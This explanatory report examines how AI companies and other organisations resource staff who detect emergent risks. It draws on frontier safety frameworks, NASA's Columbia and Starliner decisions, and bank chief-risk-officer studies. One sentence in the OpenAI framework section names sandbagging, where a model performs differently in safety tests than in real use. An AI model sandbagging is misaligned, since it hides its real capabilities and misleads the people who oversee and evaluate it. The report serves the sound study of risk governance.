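# How Organisations Resource and Empower Staff Who Identify Emergent AI Risks

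## What emergent risks are and what staff need in order to act on them

Companies that develop AI systems employ risk staff, people whose job includes finding, investigating or reporting ways those systems could cause harm, whatever their team is called. For dangers that somebody has already described, risk staff run a test, compare the result with a limit, and follow a written procedure if the result exceeds it. Other dangers have no test, and the organisation learns of them because someone notices something odd, sometimes while working on another matter. What happens next depends on the time, colleagues, computing power and information that this person has, on whether managers pass the concern on, and on whether anyone who hears it can order a halt.

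### Complex and emergent risks

An emergent risk arises from how the parts of a system interact, or appears only with new scale or a new use, so nobody has yet built a test to find it. Once such a test exists, the risk no longer counts as emergent. A complex risk has causes in several parts of a system and in how those parts affect one another, so nobody can trace the harm to a single broken part. Engineers may still understand a complex risk well and test for it every week, as they do with power lines that can fail in sequence.

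The idea of emergent risk comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that developed in the twentieth century as technical systems became more complicated. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of past disasters and their lessons for AI, explains that systems safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, so accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

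One of their examples is a faulty update to a popular security-scanning program. The update contained badly formatted data. Computers that loaded it stopped and needed a restart, and transport networks and financial markets broke down. The defect explains only why individual computers stopped. The wider breakdown happened because so many organisations ran the same program and relied on the affected machines at the same time, and nobody could have learned that by testing the scanner alone.

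*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI. Suppose a developer tests what a language model learned in training to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers then lengthen the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. A model with little knowledge of the subject may now be useful to an attacker who supplies the right documents. Somebody has to notice that the old test no longer measures the danger, even though it still gives a reassuring score.

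Kroll and colleagues would dispute part of this account. They see surprising behaviour in a poorly understood system as merely surprising, not as evidence of a new kind of capability, and they want more attention on organisations and users than on models. This dispute matters more for research priorities than for the person who has just seen the behaviour, who has no test to point to on either view.

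Staff who find a known risk are in a much easier position, because the risk comes with a test and a threshold. Campos and colleagues propose pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that safeguards work. In their hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

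OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a real case of this kind. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that, after evaluations over a few days and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in the model, which it had not yet released. The company published that conclusion the day after reaching it. Staff did not first have to argue that hacking was one of the company's concerns, because the risk category, the threshold and the response were already set. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. That document is a frontier safety framework, an AI company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models.

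### A risk that is not on the list

The 2025 framework tracks three categories of risk, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new risk is added only if it meets five criteria. It must have a plausible causal path to harm, be measurable, be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and cause harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Measurability is the hardest criterion for an emergent risk to meet. It requires that OpenAI can construct or adopt a suitable test, so a risk that has no test today is not ruled out, but somebody has to spend time and computing power building one before the risk can qualify.

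The company also keeps a list of research categories for dangers that fall short of the criteria, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. This allows the list to include risks that are only partly understood, but the framework contains no procedure for an ordinary employee to add to it.

None of the other routes fits well. Employees can use the company's policy on raising concerns to report violations of the framework or problems with its implementation, but a risk that the framework omits does not violate it. A fast track allows urgent review for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly, but not for slow or uncertain ones. The most promising route is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. It describes a broad incident plan under which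 an employee's report can lead to triage, an investigation of the root cause, repairs and possibly a retrospective. But staff must first judge whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, and a worry about next month's release may not count as an event. Changes to the companion document come from the Safety Advisory Group (company leaders who review safety evidence), five named office-holders and executive leadership, so anyone else needs one of them as a sponsor.

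OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closer to what such an employee needs. It described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed the company to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version still provides for reviews of the risk categories, both periodically and when significant new information arrives, but not for a continuing search. Other companies' policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and none received more than 10% for finding unknown risks, though companies may do more in private.

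### Five steps from noticing to checking

Where no ready-made procedure exists, a warning has to pass five steps, and staff need something different at each.

| Step | What has to happen | What staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees a sign of danger and recognises it | Information about the system and its use |
| Investigating | Someone finds out whether the danger is real, and how large | Resources: people, time, money, computing power, access |
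| Escalating | The concern reaches a person with more power to act | A reporting line that leads to a decision-maker, and protection from retaliation |
| Deciding | Someone accepts the risk, reduces it or calls a halt | Stop authority |
| Checking | Someone confirms that colleagues carried out the decision and that it worked | Follow-up: a named owner, a deadline, a record |

Staff need relevant knowledge as well as good intentions to notice emergent risks. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, yet they used each patient's past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. To see the problem, a person had to know both how the model ranked patients and how spending differs between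 groups.

Campos and colleagues recommend investigating emergent risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without limiting themselves to a list of expected harms. The testers need expertise, time and access to the model. Findings then go through stages of triage, with a more thorough review as the evidence gets stronger. This allows early hunches to be considered without a full study of each one.

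Staff usually escalate concerns through their reporting line, the chain of managers who also decide on pay, budget and promotion. Anyone passing a concern up this chain may therefore have reasons to soften it. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good news at each level can leave senior managers with a small fraction of the information they need. Even a risk that staff have noticed and investigated can go unaddressed, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, sales of bonds at a loss set off the run that brought the bank down.

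Stop authority is the right to delay or halt a release or activity without first persuading the people who run it. Kroll and colleagues distinguish it from permission to speak. Staff have stop authority when the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, so they need not argue the point each time. Their example is the engineers who keep large internet services running. Such a team sets an "error budget", an allowance for outages, and once a service has used it up, new launches wait. Senior leaders often keep the power to override, which means going ahead against the advice of risk staff, but doing so takes effort and leads to a written review.

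The error budget depends on a number that everyone can see. An emergent risk has no such number yet, so an organisation can settle in advance only who may call a halt, how long it may last, and who may lift it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but cannot call a halt. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and leadership can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision afterwards.

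It is easy to neglect checking on a promised repair, because the repair can lapse without anyone cancelling it. Campos and colleagues suggest a risk register, a central record of each risk's owner, current level and dated plan. For an emergent risk, someone also needs to write the missing test and threshold at this stage, so that the next person who sees the same sign has a procedure to follow.

### How the steps combine

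Decent performance at each step may not be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct warning has an 80% chance of passing each of the five steps, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If the organisation perfected one step, perhaps by giving investigators all the computing power they ask for, the chance would rise only to about 41%. Improving all five steps to 90% would raise it to about 59%.

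The choice of which step to improve matters more when some steps work less reliably than others. If deciding works only 20% of the time and the other four steps work 80% of the time, about 8% of warnings get through. Perfect investigation would raise that to 10%, while getting decisions to work 80% of the time would raise it to 33%.

The assumption of independence overlooks the fact that, in an organisation, one cause can weaken every step at once. A tight launch date, for example, leaves investigators less time, makes managers reluctant to pass on bad news and makes a halt more disruptive. Kroll and colleagues criticise a similar habit in engineering, where analysts multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and are falsely reassured by the tiny result.

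Suppose half of all warnings threaten no important plan and have a 95% chance of passing each step, while the other half threaten a launch and have a 65% chance. The average at each step is still 80%. About 44% of all warnings now get through, more than before, but only about 12% of those that threaten a launch do. An organisation could point to a long record of acting on concerns and still miss most of the warnings that threaten a launch.

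Staff who have seen leaders dismiss a sound warning may stop looking for new risks, while a strong investigation makes a concern harder to dismiss. Some employees skip a step by going straight to the board or a regulator. If each step succeeds 80% of the time but the links between steps are unknown, the overall success rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%. The 33% figure is therefore only an illustration and doesn't estimate the rate at any real company.

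### Safety management systems, the three lines model and safety culture

A safety management system is an organisation's documented arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks, including who is responsible for each task. Frontier safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent that AI companies publish. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists oversight and periodic updating among the features that companies' policies share. Written arrangements help when people use them to work through decisions. They can also become a formality, and Kroll and colleagues add that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none.

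In the three lines model, product teams own the risks they create, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Campos and colleagues recommend much the same division for AI developers, with a named owner for each risk and a senior executive risk officer whose main duty is risk and who does not run the product business. The auditors report to a committee of the board so that the managers they examine do not control them. The model is harder to apply to emergent risks because a company can assign an owner only to a risk it has already identified. A risk that arises between two products may belong to neither team until the risk function takes it up.

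Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people raise concerns and whether others respond. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn that managers cannot simply install it. Appointing an official critic is not enough to create it either. In experiments on team discussion, assigning one participant to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. A critic inside a company needs independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the company appears to scrutinise its risks but does not reduce them.

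## NASA's engineers before and after the Columbia accident

The American space agency NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the shuttle Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board. In both cases engineers had warned of the danger before the crew died, but their managers carried on. After the second accident NASA gave its technical specialists a separate line of authority, funding that the projects they oversee do not control, and a right to appeal as far as the head of the agency. A troubled flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 tested those changes.

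### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that the forecast cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, allowing hot gas to escape. NASA managers on the conference call challenged their evidence. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the disagreement. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

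The engineers had noticed the danger and escalated it, but all they had was a recommendation, which their own managers could withdraw.

Hot gas had already damaged seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why this had not stopped the programme, and attributed it to the "normalization of deviance", in which people repeatedly depart from their own standard without terrible consequences and come to treat the departure as normal. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on her 1996 study, stress that she traced the process to social, organisational and economic conditions that obscured safety concerns. This matters for risk staff because people can keep seeing a warning sign after they have stopped treating it as one.

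### Columbia's foam strike

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard these strikes mainly as damage to repair after landing.

The day after Columbia's launch, staff reviewing the film saw that debris had hit the wing. They were surprised by the size of the piece, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. NASA and its contractors then formed a Debris Assessment Team to investigate. The team had a computer model for predicting damage, but engineers had calibrated it on far smaller pieces of debris, so the team wanted photographs of the wing. The Defense Department had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit.

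The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Bob Page, who led the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration in Houston. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering directorate. Hale and Austin each contacted Defense Department staff informally. Rocha's request went up a reporting line that did not lead to the people running the flight.

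Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, cancelled the effort to get pictures on 22 January. She had asked other managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a formal requirement for them, and found nobody who did. At a meeting the day before, she had said that foam was not really a factor during the flight because there was little anyone could do about it.

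The engineers now had to prove that the damage was dangerous before they could get the photographs they needed to prove it. Rocha drafted an email objecting strongly to the refusal but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. On 24 January the Mission Management Team heard that the engineers' analysis showed no threat to a safe return. The uncertainty behind that analysis got little attention, and nobody checked the analysis against the condition of the wing. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February.

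Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also untested. NASA was already preparing the shuttle Atlantis for its next flight, and the board later judged that using it for a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

### The safety organisation in 2003

NASA had safety staff with wide powers on paper. In its first briefings to the board, the agency described a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the same report, concludes that this description "did not reflect reality". Shuttle safety personnel had failed to assess anomalies adequately and had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

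Resources were a large part of the board's explanation. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money and could not carry out its own detailed analyses. Its staff therefore came to meetings knowing less than the people they were supposed to challenge, and could either approve the programme's work or argue against it from a weak position. The programme itself was short of people. Board member John Logsdon said in PBS's *Columbia report background* that the programme's budget and workforce had each shrunk by 40% during the 1990s. The board also found that NASA had handed too many safety responsibilities to contractors.

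NASA reorganised after the Challenger accident. Seventeen years later, the board investigating the Columbia accident concluded that the agency had never fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger.

The board's 29 recommendations included creating an independent technical authority, which would control all technical requirements and all waivers (formal permissions to depart from a requirement). It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

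The proposal was meant to keep deviance from becoming normal. If the people who need the shuttle to fly also grant the waivers, each successful flight gives them a reason to grant the next one. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, whom Warwick quoted in Flight International's coverage of the report.

### Technical authorities and formal dissent

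NASA changed its system of governance in 2005, and NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection for dissenting opinions to the board's report. The *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook*, issued by NASA (2020) and amended in 2023, describes the system in force when Starliner flew. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and results. Three technical authorities work alongside them, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Their power comes from NASA's administrator, the head of the agency, and passes through the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer to named people at NASA's centres. The programmes they oversee do not fund them.

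These specialists give an independent view of technical risk, decide requests for waivers and run the dissent procedure for the requirements they oversee. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, an archived guide from 2008, a programme manager must follow their direction on those requirements but can appeal to a higher level. This is a limited form of stop authority. It works best where a requirement already exists, and the programme manager remains responsible for the safe conduct of the mission.

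Separate funding proved hard to maintain. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records that a senior council ordered a review in 2018, thirteen years after the reform, to define the minimum core of independently funded technical authority and identify gaps in it.

In 2003, NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which has engineers outside the programmes who can investigate a problem themselves. The Debris Assessment Team had no such engineers to call on. NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* describes the centre's work as independent testing, analysis and assessment of high-risk projects.

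For individuals who disagree with a decision, the handbook provides a procedure called formal dissent. It applies when someone judges that a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review quickly. The steps are as follows:

1. The person asks explicitly for NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it as a formal dissent.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
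3. They present the case together to the next level of management, including the relevant technical authority.
4. If the dissenter is not satisfied, he or she can appeal to the next level, and so on up to the administrator.
5. A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is possible must explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level. The handbook also forbids suppression and retribution.

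In 2003, this procedure would have let Rocha go over his manager's head without breaking the chain of command, and Ham would have had to hear from the team that wanted the pictures. It is less suited to emergent risks. A dissent needs a "clear and sound rationale", and the handbook rules out vague opposition, but an engineer who has no time to study an odd reading may have little more than a vague objection. Because the procedure applies to a decision or action, it also offers less to someone whose managers keep postponing the decision.

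### Starliner before launch

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began to buy flights to the International Space Station from private companies. The companies own their spacecraft, which changed what NASA's engineers could see. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had a limited contractual right to data from Boeing's flight simulator but did not use that right, so it never fully analysed the failures the simulator had shown.

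Starliner's thrusters, the small engines that steer it, had failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports on the investigation that NASA released in February 2026. Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator who presented it, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for a flight with astronauts without resolving the heating problem. Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" fits this history well, although the managers did at least record the risk they were accepting.

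NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, wrote in their *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that they could not establish how the decision was made to waive a requirement for backup among the thrusters of the crew module, the part of the capsule that brings astronauts home. The decision apparently lacked the flight or qualification data to justify it. The Columbia board's proposal had centred on control over waivers, and this waiver is the clearest sign that the new arrangement did not work as intended before launch.

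### Starliner in orbit

Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams launched on Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024 for a flight of eight to 14 days. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew took manual control, engineers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA and Boeing then spent about two months testing thrusters and arguing over whether the capsule could carry the astronauts home. NASA sent it back empty in September. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX Dragon.

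On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed as well. The investigation found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed any crew aboard. The decision to keep the astronauts off the capsule was therefore right, and the outcome was very different from that in 2003, when Columbia's crew died.

Accounts of how NASA reached that decision conflict. The safety panel, writing in January 2025, praised a process "rooted in a strong safety culture". It found that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice, that senior leaders stayed closely engaged, and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. The 2026 investigation found nearly the opposite on several points. Some staff felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, as the Columbia engineers had. Technical teams lacked time to evaluate data. Meetings had no published agenda, so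 people attended all of them in case one decided the crew's return. Interviewees recalled yelling, and one compared opposing the programme's position to "pushing a rock uphill". Isaacman said senior leaders had not been engaged enough.

The investigation deserves more weight than the panel on this question because its team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about how the discussions had gone. The panel had watched some of the formal reviews and spoken with managers, employees and contractors, but it did much of its work on culture through meetings with leaders. The panel's report did note confusion between a management meeting run by Boeing and a later NASA board that asked for more analysis. Conditions also changed during the flight. Roberto (2026) quotes a passage from the investigation saying that matters improved after Boeing replaced key people.

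The same passage partly explains why staff stayed silent. They believed that leaders of the Commercial Crew Program had taken a position before hearing all the views. Fear of punishment seems to have mattered less. The safety panel had heard of no reprisals against people who raised safety concerns and thought open retaliation at NASA "exceedingly unlikely". Protection from retaliation is valuable, but it did not convince staff that speaking up would make any difference.

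It was also unclear who had authority over the risk. NASA can declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" when something goes badly wrong, and had used the second label for the 2019 uncrewed test. It declared neither during the 2024 flight. In its next annual report, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low earth orbit*, the safety panel blamed this omission for confusion about priorities, decisions and who owned the risk. A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, an account of the panel's December 2025 meeting. This way of shifting power from the programme to NASA's risk staff depended on someone choosing to make a declaration.

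NASA acted on engineers' doubts about Starliner's thrusters, but conditions made this unusually easy, so it is unclear how much credit the reforms deserve for the safe outcome. NASA had a second spacecraft available, which the Columbia managers did not have in orbit. The panel also noted that by the time Starliner docked, it had met the test objectives that required a crew, so keeping the astronauts off it did little harm to the mission.

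The inspector general found that NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because the reporting rules were ambiguous. The safety panel asked for a rule requiring mishaps to be declared promptly. The investigation made 61 formal recommendations (Michigan Public, 2026), and Isaacman promised not to fly another crew until engineers had understood and corrected the causes. By September 2026, NASA did not expect to fly astronauts on Starliner before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

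### What a company could copy

A company could adopt much of NASA's system by changing its internal rules. It could fund risk staff from a budget that product managers do not control, make their direction binding until someone appeals, and require anyone who overrules them to explain why. It could also keep a small team of investigators outside its product groups, as NASA does. That team may be the most useful part to copy for emergent risks, because control over waivers has little effect when no requirement covers the risk yet.

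Companies would also face the pressures that weakened NASA's safeguards. NASA earns no profit from launches, yet witnesses in the Starliner investigation believed that programme managers could succeed only if the capsule flew. NASA has since acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. A company that needs revenue from a product has at least as strong a reason to release it. Businesses that build on another company's AI model may also, like NASA, be responsible for the result but have limited access to the supplier's data. Boeing held much of the information that NASA needed, and an expert panel had recently reviewed Boeing's safety management because of its 737 MAX airliner.

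Outside scrutiny is harder to reproduce. Congress created the safety panel in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, and the panel reports to Congress as well as to NASA. NASA's inspector general publishes findings that embarrass the agency. NASA released its Starliner investigation under an administrator who had not run the agency during the flight and had less reason to defend how the flight was handled. A chief executive who receives a similar report about their own decisions can often keep it private, unless the board, a regulator or a court intervenes.

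Public status does not guarantee resources either. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts were expected to reduce NASA's workforce to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, and the inspector general warned that staff shortages could further impede oversight of Starliner. NASA's technical authorities can lose the specialists who know when to use their formal powers, even if the cuts leave those powers intact.

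## Chief risk officers in banks: measured effects of rank and reporting line

It is hard to tell how much NASA's reforms achieved because NASA is one agency with a handful of flights to study. Banks provide more evidence because hundreds of them work under similar rules, publish details about their senior managers, and went through the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Many had a chief risk officer (a senior manager responsible for risk across the whole bank), a post that few AI companies have.

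Banks need someone with that wide a view because their exposures can add up in ways that no single department sees. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, quote Ben Bernanke, chair of the US Federal Reserve during the crisis, on how this happened at some firms. Senior managers knew about the subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) on their own books, but did not realise they had taken on more of the same risk through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities.

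Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions suffered smaller losses. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, also found benefits when they examined whom the risk officer reported to. But Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks with a chief risk officer made more use of risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

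| Study | Banks and period | What the researchers compared | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 large US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Scores for the risk officer's standing and the board's risk oversight | Higher scores went with smaller losses on a bank's worst stock-market days | Cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and lower risk |
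| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, with reporting lines for 85, July 2007 to December 2008 | Officers reporting to the board or to the chief executive | Higher stock returns with the board, lower with the chief executive | Only 13 banks had either reporting line |
| Pernell and colleagues | The 157 largest US banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Banks with one used more of the riskiest derivatives | Banks may have appointed officers because they planned to use such derivatives |

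### How the risk management index works

Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts about each bank for each year, mostly from its public filings:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
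- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

The researchers combined these features into a risk management index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the features as possible. They therefore did not have to decide how much weight to give rank relative to pay. However, the weights reflect which features tend to occur together, and a feature can be common among well-organised banks without doing much to reduce risk.

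The index does not measure whether the officer meets the board or reports to it. An alternative version also measured whether the main management risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive, and it gave similar results.

Some of the inputs are rough. Companies had to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, so the researchers assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. They also counted a chief credit, compliance or even lending officer as an "equivalent" if the job covered the whole bank. This is a loose definition of a risk officer, since a lending officer may have good reasons to want more loans.

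In 1994, 40% of the banks had a risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

### Losses in the financial crisis

The study's main measure is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

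Over the full period, the same difference in score was associated with about 5% lower tail risk in comparisons across banks, and about 13% lower tail risk when each bank was compared with itself in other years. A 13% reduction would shrink an average fall of 4.7% to roughly 4.1%, which is useful but would leave a bank exposed to most of the same shock.

The raw correlation between the index and tail risk is close to zero. The connection appears once the researchers adjust for size and other differences between banks. This adjustment makes sense because the largest banks tended to have both high scores and high tail risk, but the result then depends on adjusting correctly. For example, banks with higher scores at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for a more complicated relationship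 between holdings and size.

Ellul and Yerramilli also examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee separately. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality, while higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the full period, neither measure alone was clearly associated with tail risk. The index is therefore better evidence for strengthening the risk function as a whole than for promoting one person.

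A 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues provides more direct evidence for the officer's power. Lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

A high score did not prevent every large loss. JPMorgan scored 1.18 before the crisis, when the average was about 0.67, but in 2012 it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that the bank had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time.

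### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi and colleagues expected the reporting line to matter because a chief executive who wants growth may not welcome a risk officer's advice to slow down. An officer who reports to the board can raise that disagreement with people who have power over the chief executive.

Shares in the 85 banks with detailed information lost about 26% on average over the 18 months of the crisis. After allowing for other differences, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Return on equity, a measure of profit, followed the same pattern.

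These very large effects come from very few banks. Seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result considerably. The researchers also had to estimate the effects of fourteen other characteristics from the same 85 banks.

Rank alone made no clear difference to stock returns in this study. In the smaller sample, 31 banks had a risk officer on the executive board, the group of top managers who run the bank. Five of them reported to the board of directors and six to the chief executive. The other 20 fell into neither group, perhaps because they reported to another executive or the bank did not disclose the reporting line.

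The time directors spent on risk did seem to matter. Having a separate risk committee was associated with lower returns, but each additional meeting was associated with higher ones. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more directors from finance tended to do worse, although the result was often inconclusive. Ellul and Yerramilli count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength in their index. Expertise may help directors understand a risk without making them less willing to take it, especially if they believe shareholders will reward them for it.

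Stock returns measure how shareholders fared, and shareholders may gain from risks that later hurt depositors or taxpayers. Aebi and colleagues warn that stronger risk governance could lower a bank's performance in ordinary years. A board that judges its risk officer by profits in a good year could therefore conclude that the officer is costing the bank money.

### Risk officers who encouraged risk

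Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after American regulators tightened controls on risk in the early 2000s. Many banks responded by promoting their risk experts to executive positions. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the derivatives that the researchers considered riskiest, which were over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

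The researchers propose two explanations. The first concerns how risk managers saw their job. They had gained influence by helping banks through the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed remote. To prove their worth, they began to present themselves as able to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. A manager with that goal may see a safety margin as waste. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes risk officers using derivatives to raise risk to the allowable limits.

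The other explanation is "organizational licensing", in which managers on the trading desks felt less need to police themselves once the bank had appointed a senior officer to look after risk. This would particularly hinder the detection of emergent risks, because traders who work with a new product every day are well placed to notice when it behaves strangely. A bank that strengthened its central risk function could therefore receive fewer early warnings.

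The pattern in derivatives fits these explanations but does not prove them. A bank that had already decided to trade complicated derivatives would have good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations scored higher on their index, as one would expect if banks often did this. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell leaves open whether their officers had different aims or their chief executives and investors kept them in better check.

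The results of Pernell and colleagues are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli. Derivatives can offset a risk as well as add to it, so larger holdings do not always mean larger losses. The studies also measured different things. Pernell and colleagues compared banks that had a chief risk officer with banks that did not, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures how much standing the officer had and how closely directors monitored risk. An officer with a title, a mandate to raise returns and an inattentive board could make a bank riskier, even if a well-supported officer with a different mandate would make it safer.

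### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

Selection can bias all these comparisons in either direction. A bank with a cautious culture may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a high rank, in which case the culture's effect would be mistaken for the officer's. If banks with dangerous businesses hire the strongest officers, those officers will be associated with large losses even when they have prevented worse ones, which would hide their real benefit.

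Ellul and Yerramilli looked for both patterns in banks' responses to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with above-average tail risk that year had lower index scores over the following decade, and they did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's culture persists, which gives some reason to suspect that cautious banks do choose strong officers.

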